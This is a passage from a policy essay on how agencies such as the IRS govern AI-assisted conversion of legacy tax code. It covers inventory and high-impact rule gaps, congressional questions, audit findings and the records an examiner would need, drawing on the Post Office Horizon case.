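| A contract requires the contractor to convert it with AI | Probably |
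| A contractor chooses to use AI on its own initiative | No |
| The finished program runs every night | No |

The third row shows the largest gap. Under the policy, staff must not record AI that a contractor chooses to use on its own, and they only have to consider requiring disclosure, as under the White House memo on buying AI. An integrator could use a model to write most of a tax system without that use appearing in the inventory.

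A listed use may still escape the stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, which require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The policy does not mention converting old code, so an official has to decide whether tax bills rest on the code, which is the model's output, or on the program's output, in which case the model's part ended earlier. In practice, officials lean towards the second reading. FedScoop counted at least 16 IT uses in the IRS part of the Treasury's published inventory, and the department had classed only one as high-impact.

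The converted program would still need the usual security approval and software testing, and staff who use a model to write it must review what it produces. If the usual testing were thorough, the gap in the AI rules would do little harm. Any program that decides what people owe or receive should meet the same standard for records and independent tests, whether a person or a model wrote it. This would do more good than extending the AI rules to every program a model has worked on, which would be a mistake because that will soon include nearly all software.

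### What House members asked the IRS

In December 2025, 11 House Democrats wrote to the acting IRS commissioner about the agency's plans to convert the Individual Master File with AI. Eight of the ten questions in their letter (Office of Gwen Moore, 2025) fall under at least one of the four conditions.

| Condition | What the members asked |
|---|---|
| Access | Which systems and functions use AI-written code, since when, and what comes next; whose technology it is, and on what terms and at what cost |
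| Reasons | What study the IRS did beforehand; how it decides between AI and human-only coding |
| Independent testing | Whether outside auditors take part; how reviewers look for hidden errors that standard testing would miss |
| Responsibility | Who approves code, with what qualifications and at which stages; whether a governance policy covers the work |

The other two concern technical obstacles in COBOL and the protection of taxpayer data.

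These are good questions, and any legislature could send them to any agency that plans an AI rewrite. The members supported them with evidence from 2025 that AI-written code is often wrong. That evidence is out of date, but the questions don't depend on it. The members did not ask whether the IRS keeps its prompts or other records of how the code was produced. They also asked only about COBOL, although the part of the file that the IRS has already replaced was in assembly code. The agency could therefore answer truthfully and still leave out the programs that matter most.

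The letter also shows how little information Congress had. At a briefing in May 2025, Treasury told congressional staff that the IRS was giving up earlier efforts to modernize the source code and would maintain its old systems. That is hard to reconcile with the goal IRS leaders set the same year, to finish most of the modernization within two years. No reply to the letter is publicly known. The February policy partly answers the question about governance, but not the ones about particular systems.

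Later audits suggest that the IRS would struggle to answer auditors' questions from its records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025. The IRS had not publicly reported 65 of them because they were sensitive or were research. A GAO summary adds that the agency's inventory did not give the expected benefit for more than a quarter of uses and left out several tools that officials said they were using to build criminal cases.

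In September 2026 TIGTA reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of these uses (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). TIGTA also reviewed how the IRS checked the data behind five high-impact uses, and found documents describing the tests for only one (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS managers told the auditors that they had done the checks but had not made documenting them a priority. The IRS agreed to improve and promised assessments for all the high-impact uses it had in operation "as of November 2026".

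Five cases are too few to support a percentage, and none of this evidence concerns converted code. The managers may well have done the checks, but an auditor can't verify a test that left no record. An agency that leaves tests unrecorded for its most sensitive uses of AI is unlikely to keep better records on a code conversion that it doesn't class as high-impact.

### Records to keep

An agency that plans an AI rewrite should write the following records into the contract and the project plan before any model generates code.

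| Record | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the code, with the dates it was in use | Rerun an old case on the program that decided it |
| For each change: the model and version, the instructions it had, and the person who approved it | Find every file that one bad instruction affected, and know whom to ask |
| Each business rule, with its law or ruling and the reason for it | Tell a deliberate choice from a mistake |
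| The tests, who wrote them, and the results, including the differences found in parallel running and how staff resolved them | Repeat the tests and add new ones |
| Known faults, with the cases each may have affected | Establish whether a fault could explain a disputed figure |
| Every manual change to live data, with the name of whoever made it | Rule out, or find, the kind of alteration that Fujitsu staff could make |

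The last two have nothing to do with AI. Horizon's victims needed them most, and both auditors and the opposing side in a court case should have access to them.

The agency has to keep what the model produced as well as the prompt, because running the prompt again would probably give different code.

Current retention periods for these records are too short. The IRS keeps prompt logs for one year, under a federal schedule meant for transitory and intermediary records, and keeps test logs only until newer ones replace them. It generally has three years to reassess a tax return, so a taxpayer could receive a bill two years after the IRS deleted the prompts that would help explain the calculation. One year is enough for chats with an office assistant, but prompts that shaped a tax program are closer to a specification. The agency should keep them with its documents on the AI use itself, which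 the same policy preserves until three years after the use ends.

Giving the model invented cases instead of real taxpayers' data is a better way to protect personal data that prompts may contain than deleting the prompts early. The complete log of a large rewrite is only text and would probably fit on a laptop, so storage is no obstacle to keeping it.

Even life plus three years may be too short where people can go to prison. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. When Lord Beamish, then an MP, first raised its faults, the Post Office had no information on the system, and campaigners pieced together the details from the accounts of people who came forward. In March 2026, some three decades after branches used Capture, the first conviction linked to it was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the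 appeal. The subpostmaster had died, and her elderly husband was pursuing the case.

An agency could cheaply check whether its records are good enough by picking ten past decisions at random each year and giving them to an auditor who has never worked with the supplier. Without asking the supplier for anything, the auditor would try to trace each decision to the version of the program that made it, the rule that program applied, the law behind the rule and the person who approved it.
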